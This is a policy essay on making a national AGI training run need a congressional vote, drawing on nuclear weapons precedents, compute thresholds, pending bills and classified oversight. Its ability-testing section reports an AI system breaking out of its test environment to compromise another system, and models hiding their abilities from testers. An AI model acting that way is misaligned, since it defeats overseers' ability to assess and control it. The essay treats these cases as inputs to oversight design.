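Nearly 15 years passed before Congress gave the permission that the 2003 rule required. Little of that delay was due to the rule, because no administration in between pressed for a low-yield warhead. John Spratt told the House, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record, that Bush's officials disavowed any intention of building one even while they were seeking the repeal.

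In February 2018 the Trump administration proposed lowering the yield of some W76 warheads, which the Navy's submarines carry on Trident missiles. The modified version is the W76-2. Congress gave permission in a single sentence of the annual defence law of 13 August 2018, under which the energy secretary "may carry out the engineering development phase, and any subsequent phase" of a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The wording follows Warner's almost exactly, so the drafters evidently meant to satisfy his rule. They also left his 2003 provision in place, and the notes to the U.S. Code still list it directly below the 2018 sentence.

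So the executive did ask Congress for the permission the rule required, but Congress set few conditions in that sentence. It included no limit on the number of warheads and no end date, and by including "any subsequent phase" it gave up the chance to vote again between development and production. Members who disliked the warhead could oppose it in committee or by amendment, but on final passage they had to vote for or against the whole defence bill.

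### Nuclear trade with India

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows major nuclear exports only under a formal agreement with the buyer's government. Most agreements take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against them. But if the president exempts an agreement from one of the Act's standard conditions, it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. One condition is that the buyer open all its nuclear sites to international inspection. India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would open only its civilian reactors, so its agreement needed an exemption.

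Two years earlier, Congress had passed a law that let Bush negotiate on these terms but kept the final decision for itself. The House approved the bill 359 to 68 in July 2006, according to Voteview's *109th Congress > House > Vote 1079* (2006), and the Senate approved it 85 to 12 in November. Opinio Juris' *U.S. Senate Approves U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2006) interpreted the Senate result as a sign that Washington would now help friendly countries with civilian nuclear power even if they stayed outside the treaties.

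Bush sent Congress the finished agreement on 10 September 2008, with the assessment of proliferation risks that the Act requires. Representative Howard Berman introduced a bill to approve it on 25 September, and the House passed the bill two days later by 298 to 117. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs giving India nuclear fuel* describes a Saturday session with no debate on the agreement, while members were working on the financial crisis. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved an identical bill by 19 to 2 without a written report, according to a Senate notice on the *United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act* (2008). The full Senate passed the House's bill on 1 October by 86 to 13. Bush signed it on 8 October, 13 days after Berman introduced it.

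This approval was an ordinary bill, so Congress could add terms. The law held back American export licences until India's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency was in force and India had declared which sites it covered. Congress did not get inspections of India's military reactors, which mattered most to critics of the deal. They argued that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would help India make more weapons. The administration waited for the law before signing the agreement with India on 10 October.

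### Whether Congress is a rubber stamp

One objection to an approval requirement is that Congress will approve anything a president calls vital to national security. If so, the laboratory would submit its report and cite foreign rivals, and both chambers would approve the training run because few members want to be blamed for losing a race to those rivals.

These cases give the objection considerable support. All three presidents got their permission. A future president could reuse Reagan's argument about the Geneva talks almost word for word in a race to build AGI. The W76-2 and India votes also show that Congress can satisfy an approval requirement without paying much attention. The House passed the India bill without debate, on a Saturday during a financial crisis, and probably did not study the agreement closely that week, although the 2006 law had already given members a chance to consider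 the idea at length.

Reagan called all 100 MX missiles essential, but Congress let him deploy only half. The House passed the first MX resolution by six votes and the second by seven. That autumn it voted 211 to 208 to remove the money for another 12 missiles, then reversed itself 214 to 210, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs*.

We cannot infer how often Congress would refuse from three cases that all ended in approval. A president who expects to lose will often change the plan first or not ask at all, and requests that are never made don't appear in the voting record. This deterrent effect could be large or close to zero.

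The cases ended the same way, but Congress examined the MX most closely. For that missile, it had required a report with set contents, a resolution dealing only with that question, and guaranteed time for debate. It dealt with the W76-2 in one sentence of a very long bill. The model clause would also let the laboratory get its approval through a sentence in a larger bill, because subsection (f) accepts any funding law that names the act and refers to the section. A stricter draft would accept only a separate joint resolution, though a later Congress could override that requirement too.

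The presidents in these cases also mostly got what they asked for, so the cases are weak evidence of how a president would react to a flat refusal. The closest Congress came to refusing was the limit of 50 missiles, which Weinberger accepted. None of these laws restricted the use of weapons the military already had, whereas the nuclear first-use bills would.

### Whether Congress could approve anything

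The opposite objection is that Congress is too divided to approve even a sensible request. O'Keefe treats this as perhaps the best argument against his own scheme. He replies that automation without closer oversight would be worse. He also argues that item-by-item control is not new, since early Congresses decided the number of soldiers and even their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. He would divide the staff of his proposed AI research office into majority and minority teams, with some shared nonpartisan staff, so that each party would have experts it trusted. He admits that this is unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

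O'Keefe gives a good reason why Congress ought to decide, but little evidence that it would manage to. The precedents support his argument. In 1985 a Republican president won four votes in ten days, two of them in a Democratic House. In 2008 a Congress controlled by Democrats approved an unpopular Republican president's India agreement a month before an election. Fox News (2015) reports that Speaker Nancy Pelosi supported it even though other Democrats, such as Ellen Tauscher, spoke against it.

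Congress moved quickly for different reasons in the two cases. The MX law forced a vote whether or not the leaders wanted one. The India bill depended on cooperation, because the House used a procedure that limits debate and needs a two-thirds majority, and the Senate's timetable needed the consent of every senator. One determined opponent could have delayed the bill past the end of the session, and Bush thanked the Senate leaders of both parties for bringing it to a vote before the adjournment. The laboratory could not count on that much goodwill, so the MX rules are the better model for it. They would not guarantee approval, but even a vote against approval after a debate would be a decision, and the objection is that a chamber might never make one.

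The parties have also moved further apart since then. Even in 2003, a House amendment in the debate over low-yield weapons failed by 199 to 226, largely on party lines, according to the American Institute of Physics. A future president would probably find it harder than Reagan did to win over 61 members of the other party. Attitudes to AI are still less partisan than attitudes to many other subjects, which might help, but members could quickly come to vote on a president's flagship project according to whether they support the president.

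### After the elections of November 2026

Both objections can be right at different times, depending largely on who controls Congress. When the president's party holds both chambers, a guaranteed vote lets it approve a training run without opposition votes. The check then depends on dissent within that party. Eight Republican senators voted against Reagan's missiles, so such dissent does occur, but it is not dependable. When the other party holds even one chamber, the president has to bargain, and the danger becomes refusal rather than easy approval.

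The United States is about to move from the first situation to the second. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, and about 260 of the 435 House seats. Trump will be president for two more years.

If the approval requirement were already law and Trump wanted the laboratory's run approved, he would need Democratic votes in both chambers. With a guaranteed vote and every Republican in favour, he would need more than 40 House Democrats, about one in six, and six Senate Democrats, with the vice president breaking the tie. Reagan won more Democrats than that in 1985, 61 in the House and ten in the Senate. Without the guaranteed vote, ordinary Senate rules would apply and Trump would need 16 Senate Democrats.

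Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, quotes Adrienne Ramsay, a former congressional and budget official, who thinks the result gives Democrats "a strong defensive hand" against the executive but only a modest ability to pass laws. If a training run required congressional approval, a party with that defensive strength could stop it without passing a law.

Enacting the requirement would be much harder. Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" under a Democratic Congress and then probably make deals, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The scholar Philip Wallach told Stevenson such coalitions no longer look inconceivable, particularly for proposals that return power from the presidency to Congress.

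The MX restriction suggests an easier way to enact an approval requirement. Reagan signed it, though it limited his own missile, because it was part of a defence bill he needed. Trump also needs defence and spending laws, and Democrats could put an approval requirement in one. But the MX restriction applied only to money for a single fiscal year. A similar requirement would bind the laboratory only until the money ran out, and Congress would have to pass it again the following year.

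Changes in control of Congress also make end dates more important. If the outgoing Republican Congress had approved a one-year deployment in December 2026, the president would have to ask a Democratic Congress to renew it in December 2027.

### Why a training run differs from a missile

The limit on the MX worked because missiles come in countable units and take years to build. According to a White House (1985) statement from the day Reagan sent his report, the first 21 missiles were in production, the Air Force would begin deploying them in 1986, and all 100 would be ready by December 1989. Congress could approve 21 in March, reconsider in May, and settle on 50 before any were in silos.

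Congress would have less time to limit a training run than it had to limit the MX. The Senate voted for a limit eight weeks after the last MX approval. Eight weeks into a 100-day run, the laboratory would have done more than half the training, and the House and the president would still have to act. Congress also cannot approve half a model as it approved half the missiles. It could approve half the computation and ask for test results before approving the rest, but the unfinished model might already have some of the abilities that worried members.

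Model weights also differ from missiles in how much each additional copy costs. Congress could control the number of MX missiles through the budget because 21 of them cost $1.5 billion, or about $71 million each. Once the laboratory has paid for one set of weights, it can make another for almost nothing, but it cannot copy the hardware that runs them. The closest equivalent to the limit of 50 missiles would therefore be a limit on the number of chips or users in a deployment, and it would work only if somebody could check that no copies were running elsewhere.

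The rule on low-yield warheads relied on the formal stages into which the Energy Department had long divided warhead development. In 2003, senators could name one stage and ban everything from that point on. The department could still change an existing warhead quickly, completing the first W76-2 in February 2019, six months after Congress gave permission. Changing an existing AI model can take days. Developers also have no agreed stage that corresponds to engineering development, and an experiment becomes a major training run by continuing for longer on more chips.

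Members voting on the MX also had a good idea of what they were buying. They argued about whether the missile would survive an attack and whether it would help in the Geneva arms talks, but they knew its range and that it would carry ten warheads. The laboratory, however, could give Congress only a forecast of a model's abilities before the training run.

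## What would trigger the vote

AI development doesn't come in units like missiles or warhead phases, so an approval requirement must define its own. It can define them by computation, ability or use. The model clause would need all three, because each fails in cases that another handles.

### Counting operations

Training is mostly multiplication and addition, so a run is usually measured by counting these operations. The Senate's main bill on testing advanced AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Suppose each of the laboratory's 100,000 chips can perform 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieves only 40% of that speed because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

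- Speed of the machine: 100,000 × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8×10¹⁹ operations a second
- Time to reach the line: 10²⁶ ÷ 8×10¹⁹ = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days
- Total after 100 days (8.64 million seconds): about 6.9×10²⁶ operations

The finished run would use somewhat more computation than xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which the research institute Epoch AI estimated took about 5×10²⁶ operations to train. The leading companies have probably used far more since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

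With ten times as many chips, the laboratory would cross the line in about 35 hours. Machines of roughly that size exist. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip with about half the speed assumed here. At 40% of full speed, Colossus 2 would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under two days. A duty to notify Congress on crossing the line would therefore be useless. The laboratory should need approval before it starts any run it expects to cross the line, and should have to stop if a run it expected to stay below the line reaches it.

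The statute also has to specify how officials count operations, because the 40% utilization rate is only an estimate and varies with the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for ordinary training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, the later stage of practice and reward. At 10%, the laboratory could do reinforcement learning on every chip for 57 days and stay below 10²⁶ operations. If officials instead counted every chip at its full rated speed, the laboratory would reach the threshold in under six days whatever the chips were doing, and an inspector could check the total from a list of chips and the time elapsed. Congress could raise the threshold to offset the higher count. It would also have to name the number format, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. Denain and Wu credit the same chip with about 1×10¹⁵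 operations a second in one format and 1.5×10¹⁵ in another.

Outsiders can't reliably count the operations used in a training run. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, a model sold to the public, took between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶ operations, so it could be above or below the threshold. Outsiders would know even less about a secret run, so the law would have to require the laboratory to keep logs.

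### Training in pieces

Suppose the laboratory splits its 100 days of training into seven stages of about 14 days, each using just under 9.9×10²⁵ operations. If the statute counts each run separately, no stage needs approval, even though the final weights are the same as those from a single run. The obvious fix is to count all the operations used to produce the weights, including those used to train earlier versions. The second stage would then cross the threshold about four hours after it began.

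A running total also works for a model that never stops training. If a laboratory updated its model with new data every night, nobody could say when one run ended and the next began. Once Congress had approved a total, the laboratory would need another vote only to exceed it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with because a small amount can change a model a great deal. According to The Decoder, the phases that taught models to reason in 2025 typically used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, at most a hundredth of the line. The laboratory's machine could do 10²⁴ in three and a half hours, so the laboratory could buy a model that a company had trained with 10²⁷ operations and in an afternoon teach it to plan cyberattacks. If the law counted only the laboratory's own operations, this training would be far too small to need a vote.

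Counting the company's work as well would trigger too many votes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Agencies normally adapt commercial models, as the president's June memorandum directs, and an agency that tuned one of these to sort invoices would need an act of Congress. The statute could exempt small additions, but an exemption for anything under 10²⁴ would also cover an entire reasoning phase like those of 2025. Congress could not tell the invoice model from the cyberattack model by the amount of computation. Exempting or singling out "reasoning training" by name would not help much either, because the term has no precise definition, as The Decoder notes.

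In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's skill for a fraction of the computation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. When staff deliberately train a model on a larger one's output, the statute could add the larger model's operations to the smaller one's total. Deliberate distillation is hard to prove from outside the laboratory. The Chinese model GLM-5, for example, often identifies itself as Claude, but it may have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. The laboratory's staff would know what data they had used, so the president's request could list that data.

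The total should leave out experiments whose weights the laboratory throws away. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the laboratory followed OpenAI's pattern, its $720 million run would come with nearly $7 billion of other computation, and a rule that counted all of it would send routine research to Congress. The drawback of the exemption is that the laboratory would learn how to get more from each approved operation through experiments that Congress never voted on.

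### The same ability for less computation

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as methods improve. The best figures are for the price of using a model rather than training one, but they indicate the pace. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a lower estimate, about threefold a year, for one set of competition mathematics problems. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier.

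If the computation needed for training fell by only a factor of three each year, matching the laboratory's model two years later would take 7.7×10²⁵ operations. The same machine could perform them in 11 days and stay below the threshold.

No training threshold covers added computation at the time of use either, because it does not change the model's weights. For problems a model can solve at all, letting it compute for longer on each one often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Training can still add skills that no amount of extra time would bring out. The laboratory could run a modest model on all 100,000 chips and get results that testers never saw when they gave it a few minutes per problem.

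Larger training runs also don't always produce markedly better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any other model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. This is a serious defect in a computation threshold for a law that covers the whole industry, and Epoch AI warns that such laws must either cope with a great many models or keep raising the threshold. A national AGI project would make few large runs, so a false alarm would lead to one unnecessary vote in Congress. Computation is a crude measure, but officials can plan and limit it before training begins, which they can't do with a model's ability.

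### Testing for ability

An ability trigger needs a list of abilities and a test for each. A bipartisan House bill would monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Another bill, which Representative Greg Casar presented in September, lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Research ability is easier to test than deception. Testers can time a model on research tasks and compare it with specialists, but almost any current chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a deception trigger would cover nearly all of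 them.

An organisation that wants a model to pass should not be the one testing it. The Senate bill and a draft that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office summarised would both put testing in the Energy Department, which in the running example would be testing its own model. Testers who report to Congress would be a better choice. They would need the weights, plenty of computing time, and the freedom to train the model a little further, since that may bring out an ability that was not visible before.

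They could test the model at fixed points, say at 10²⁶ operations and each doubling after that (days 14.5, 29 and 58), and again at the end of training. At $3 per chip-hour, each day the machine stood idle for tests would cost $7.2 million. The laboratory could instead keep training while testers examined a saved copy, but the results would then apply to a model several days out of date.

Testers will sometimes discover an ability only after the run has finished. A statute cannot sensibly forbid staff to produce an ability that nobody could have predicted, but it can make the discovery the trigger for a vote. On finding a listed ability, the laboratory would have to stop training, inform Congress within a day or two, and use the weights only for tests until Congress approves other uses. For runs below the computation threshold, this would be the only check before deployment.

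Testing also carries risks. Whitesides's office describes a recent case in which an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's system. A model might also hide what it can do, which the Senate bill counts as "scheming behavior", so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a high one. Managers who don't want a pause would have a reason to avoid testing, so the statute should fix the test dates.

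The table applies the training triggers to five plans.

| The laboratory's plan | Counting each run separately | Counting everything behind the weights | Testing for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-day run | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval if testers find a listed ability |
| Seven 14-day stages | No approval | Needs approval before the second stage | As above |
| Brief reinforcement learning on a purchased large model | No approval | Needs approval unless small additions are exempt | As above |
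| A small model distilled from a large one | No approval | Needs approval only if the large model's operations count | As above |
| An existing model with far more computing time per problem | No approval | No approval | Needs approval only if testers allow it as much time |

### Where deployment begins

The number of people with access would make a poor deployment threshold because it is only loosely related to the danger. If 300,000 soldiers used the laboratory's model to draft travel claims, they would pose little risk. Five officers using it to select targets, or one official directing 50,000 copies of it, would pose much more. The statute could therefore list sensitive uses that need approval at any scale, as O'Keefe does with his Protected Use Cases, and set a limit on scale for everything else.

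Chips are probably the best unit for that limit, though a limit of 1,000 chips would permit more work each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The definition of deployment should cover any use of a model except testing, including internal use by the people who built it. Whitesides's office notes that the largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to write code and run experiments. If a laboratory's staff used a new model to design its successor, the model could affect the whole project without anyone outside the laboratory ever using it.

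These provisions would fill the gap that the model clause left for its definitions. The figures are illustrative.

> A training run is above the training threshold if (1) the total operations used to produce the weights would pass 10²⁶ or, after an approval, the approved figure; or (2) a required test finds a listed ability. The total includes the operations used to train earlier versions of the model and any model whose output staff chose as training data. Work that adds fewer than 10²⁴ operations to a purchased model can be above the threshold only under (2). A use is above the deployment threshold if it is on the list of sensitive uses or runs on more than 1,000 chips. Use includes internal use by the developer, but not a test that follows a written plan and affects nobody outside the test.

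### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that did not comply would be barred from deploying their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

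The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The bill requires no such approval for training or deployment.

The bill does not specify whether computation from separate stages is added together. It defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "deploy, and run" models as well as to train them, so lawyers could dispute whether the total includes the computation that generates synthetic data.

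The ban applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use its model in-house for a year without triggering the ban. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) objects that developers need not disclose anything before training or internal use. It is a generally favourable review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risks from AI. The bill does go slightly further than this objection suggests, because a person becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run" for use in commerce. The secretary could therefore ask for information at that stage, but only after learning that the run existed.

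The wording leaves larger gaps for a national AGI project. If the developer is the United States as a whole, a model that moves from the Energy Department to the Pentagon never leaves the developer's custody. The bill also covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a model built to plan military operations on a classified network is hard to describe that way.

The duties also fall on a "person", and courts presume that this word excludes the government. In Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019), the Postal Service had asked the Patent Office to cancel a company's patent under a statute that allowed any "person" other than the patent's owner to do so. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" under that statute. Context can overcome the presumption, but little in S. 2938 would do so. A company that runs a national laboratory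 under contract is a person, so the bill might cover the contractor, if its work also met the bill's commerce requirement, but not the department that gives it orders.

The bill directs the energy secretary to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". But if the government took over a leading company, much of the bill might stop applying to that company's models.

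### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on less capable but still advanced systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The laboratory's machine would reach that number in about 35 hours.

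The definition of superintelligence matters more for a national AGI project, because the project's legality could depend on whether the definition includes AI that only matches human performance. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. That definition would permanently ban AGI in the usual sense. Stan's account of the bill text describes a system that beats human performance in most domains, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes one that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, a model that only equalled people would escape the permanent ban but not the pause.

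The Sanders-Casar bill has a second definition, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and meeting either definition is enough. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence as requiring all of long autonomous operation, human-level performance in most domains, and the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape control. A model that could plan a coup but could not alter itself might therefore meet the Sanders-Casar definition but not the Hawley-Blumenthal one. Officials would have to infer the ability to overthrow a government from narrower tests, because nobody could safely test it directly.

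The sponsors' summary applies the ban to any "person or entity", which is broader than "person" alone but does not mention the government. Other parts of the scheme seem written for companies. According to Roll Call, firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The laboratory might never deploy its model publicly. Entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which makes little sense for the Energy Department, though its officials could perhaps face the prison terms of up to 20 years that the bill sets for individuals.

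The bill also gives Congress no vote on particular systems. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would end the pause by hiring its staff and issuing rules, and would then decide what others may build. If the president wanted a national AGI project, an official who works for the president would decide whether to allow it.

### What makes a project state-run

An approval requirement for government projects should name the government and avoid the word "person". It also has to cover companies that do the government's work, without treating every supplier as a public project.

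> *State-run.* A training run is state-run if a federal agency (1) carries it out, directly or through a contractor; (2) pays for more than half of the computation, or supplies the site or the chips; (3) decides what the developer trains the model to do or refuse; or (4) orders the run under the Defense Production Act or any other law. Any use of a model by or for an agency is state-run, whoever trained the model. These rules bind the United States, its agencies and officers, and anyone who acts for them.

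Item (1) covers a national laboratory that a university or company operates. Items (3) and (4) would cover an order to Anthropic to retrain Claude without its restrictions, even if the company owned the chips and did all the work. An order that only gave the Pentagon priority access to an existing product would not make the original training state-run, but the Pentagon's use of the product would count as state-run.

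Item (2) is the most debatable. A company training its own commercial model on Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine planned for Argonne, would need a vote if the run crossed the threshold, because the public supplied the site. Some companies might therefore avoid federal machines. Without item (2), however, the department could lend its largest machine to a friendly company and buy the resulting model without a vote.

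No definition of training fully covers purchased models. A company might train a model at its own expense because officials had hinted that they would buy it. Item (3) would apply if the Pentagon had supplied a specification, but nobody could prove much from a hint. Congress could then vote only on the model's use. This is acceptable for ordinary commercial models, because requiring approval for all private training would turn a check on the executive into a licensing system for the whole industry.

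### Who may change the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold in a statute is clear and hard to manipulate, but it goes out of date. Agencies can update a threshold faster, and Congress lets them do so for most technical rules. Here, however, the agency would be setting the threshold for its own project. An energy secretary who raised it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would exempt the laboratory's entire 100-day run from a vote.

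S. 2938 avoids this by requiring Congress to enact any new definition. But the bill has no expedited procedure, so under ordinary Senate rules 41 senators could block any change, including one that tightens the rule. If better methods let the laboratory build a dangerous model with 5×10²⁵ operations, the secretary could propose a lower threshold, but the old one would remain until both chambers acted.

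A trigger that is easier to tighten than to loosen would work better. The secretary, or preferably the independent testers, could lower the compute threshold or add an ability to the list immediately, while raising the threshold or removing an ability would require a joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, the stricter rule would stand. The testers could abuse this power by setting the threshold so low that every experiment needed a vote, so the statute should include a floor, perhaps 10²⁵ operations, and let only Congress set the threshold below it.

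Congress could also write the law so that the threshold halves every January unless a later statute stops it. No official would have to decide when to lower it, but Congress would have to guess the right rate, and halving might be much too slow. The ability tests would still have to cover what the count missed.

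## How Congress could decide on a classified project

A joint resolution of approval is a public law on which all 535 members of Congress may vote, but the facts most important to that vote may be secret. Before approving a training run, members would want to know how well the laboratory guards the weights, what its earlier models could do and how close foreign rivals are. If the Energy Department classified the project, executive officials would hold nearly all of this information and decide how much to share with Congress. Congress has long had the same problem with weapons and spying. It has several ways of learning secrets, but most inform only a few members and lead to no vote.

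### Closed sessions

Each chamber can clear its galleries and debate in secret. In the Senate, the doors close as soon as one senator makes the motion and another seconds it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. The House closes its doors only if a majority agrees. In November 2005 Senate Democrats, then in the minority, used the Senate rule without warning to discuss intelligence about Iraq. The House voted down a similar attempt the following year.

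Every member can attend a closed session, but few staff may stay, so most members must judge what they hear without their own advisers. The chamber can fine, censure or expel a member who reveals what happened.

The Senate held 57 closed sessions from 1929 to 2014. In June 1984 it discussed anti-satellite missiles in secret while working on the defence bill that also restricted the MX, and in November 2006 it met in secret on the bill that let President Bush negotiate nuclear trade with India. Both times it then passed a public bill. It could handle the laboratory's request the same way, but officials who wanted approval would supply most of the evidence, and members can't check much of it in a few hours.

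### Special access programs

Agencies put some of their most sensitive work into special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level normally requires. Which members of Congress hear about a program depends on who runs it, and the U.S. Code has a different section for each case. *10 USC 119* covers the Pentagon. *Congressional oversight of special access programs* covers the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Another section covers the department's other laboratories. *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* covers the intelligence agencies, whose versions are called "controlled access programs". In 2022 Congress added *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which applies to secret programs anywhere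 else in the government, including those the president sets up directly.

| Who runs the project | Who must hear of it before it starts | Wait after notice | What officials may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days | Sensitive details in reports, which then go only to each panel's chairman and senior minority member |
| NNSA laboratory | The same committees | 30 days, but the NNSA's head can waive it | The same details |
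| Other Energy Department laboratory | Party leaders, the committees that oversee and fund the department, and two general oversight committees | 30 days | Details in the regular reports, though the same committees must still receive them |
| Intelligence agency | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and party leaders | None | No waiver |
| Anyone else | The four party leaders | 30 days | No waiver |

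None of these rules leads to a vote. A committee that dislikes a program can try to cut its budget, but if the committees do nothing, the program may start when the 30 days are up.

The rules also work badly for a project that moves between agencies. If a science laboratory trained the model and the Pentagon then used it, one set of committees would hear about the training and another about the use. An approval requirement should therefore name one group of members who receive all the information about the model, whichever agency has it.

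Several presidents have declined to treat even the notice as a strict duty. When Donald Trump signed a spending law in 2017, he wrote that he expected to give the 30 days' notice in most situations "as a matter of comity", meaning courtesy between the branches. He added that he might have to act sooner to protect very sensitive information (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

### Covert action

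Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each covert action in a finding, a document that explains why the action is necessary. The intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit access to eight members of Congress: the four party leaders, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this "Gang of Eight" to a 1980 law.

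The other committee members then get only a general description. After 180 days the president must either show them the finding or give the eight leaders reasons for continuing to withhold it. The laboratory could complete a 100-day training run in that time. The statute also covers cases in which the president tells nobody in advance, requiring him to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

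The eight leaders can object in private, but the statute gives them no vote. Training a model would not count as covert action, which means secretly influencing conditions abroad, but using the finished model to sabotage a foreign data centre could well count. Even then, the president could not use a finding to avoid the approval requirement, because a finding may not authorise anything that violates a statute.

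### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to combining secrecy with real power in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977). Its 18 members came from both chambers and had sole charge of bills on nuclear energy, civilian and military. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear program, had to keep them "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes a committee that jealously guarded nuclear secrets no other committee could see. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to the floor, though both chambers still had to pass them.

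With a similar committee for AI, members who had followed the project for years could examine the secret evidence and recommend approving or rejecting the laboratory's request. The other 517 members would have to trust them, and the nuclear committee's record gives some reason for caution. Observers credit it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and most of the progress in civilian nuclear power. These achievements all expanded the nuclear program, and a committee whose importance depends on a national AGI project may also come to favor expanding it.

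Other members eventually wanted to know more, and in 1974 both chambers passed a bill requiring the joint committee to report to them every year, as far as possible in open session and from unclassified material, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802 Nuclear Energy Reports* (1974). The 1977 law that abolished the committee's statutory role required the energy secretary to keep the ordinary committees "fully and currently informed" instead. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but the Senate left the idea out of its reforms that autumn.

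### Whether a classified annex is law

A classified annex is a secret document that accompanies a bill or committee report and directs how agencies run or fund a program. Three national security laws normally come with annexes each year. The committees invite members to read them in a secure room, but few do, according to *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill, 2016). Congress has never published one, even in part. Some annexes give detailed orders about computing. The annex to the 2014 intelligence law required the director of national intelligence to create a system to oversee the agencies' shared information technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

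An annex has no legal force of its own, because the chambers pass and the president signs only the bill. Congress therefore puts a sentence in the public law that gives legal force to some or all of the annex. Rudesill, a law professor, counted 124 such provisions in 68 laws over 36 years. Presidents have mostly accepted the practice, but they have refused to be bound when Congress drafted carelessly.

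In 1989 a defence law gave force to parts of an annex that had not reached the president with the bill. George H. W. Bush objected in his signing statement that a law's terms must be "fixed and available at the time of presentment", and he treated the two sections as unenacted (White House, 1989). The next year Congress wrote that the annex would have force "as if enacted into law". Bush replied that this phrase showed it had not been enacted (White House, 1990). Bush (1992) described another annex as "incorporated" in a spending law "by reference", but read its limits on special access programs as subject to his constitutional powers.

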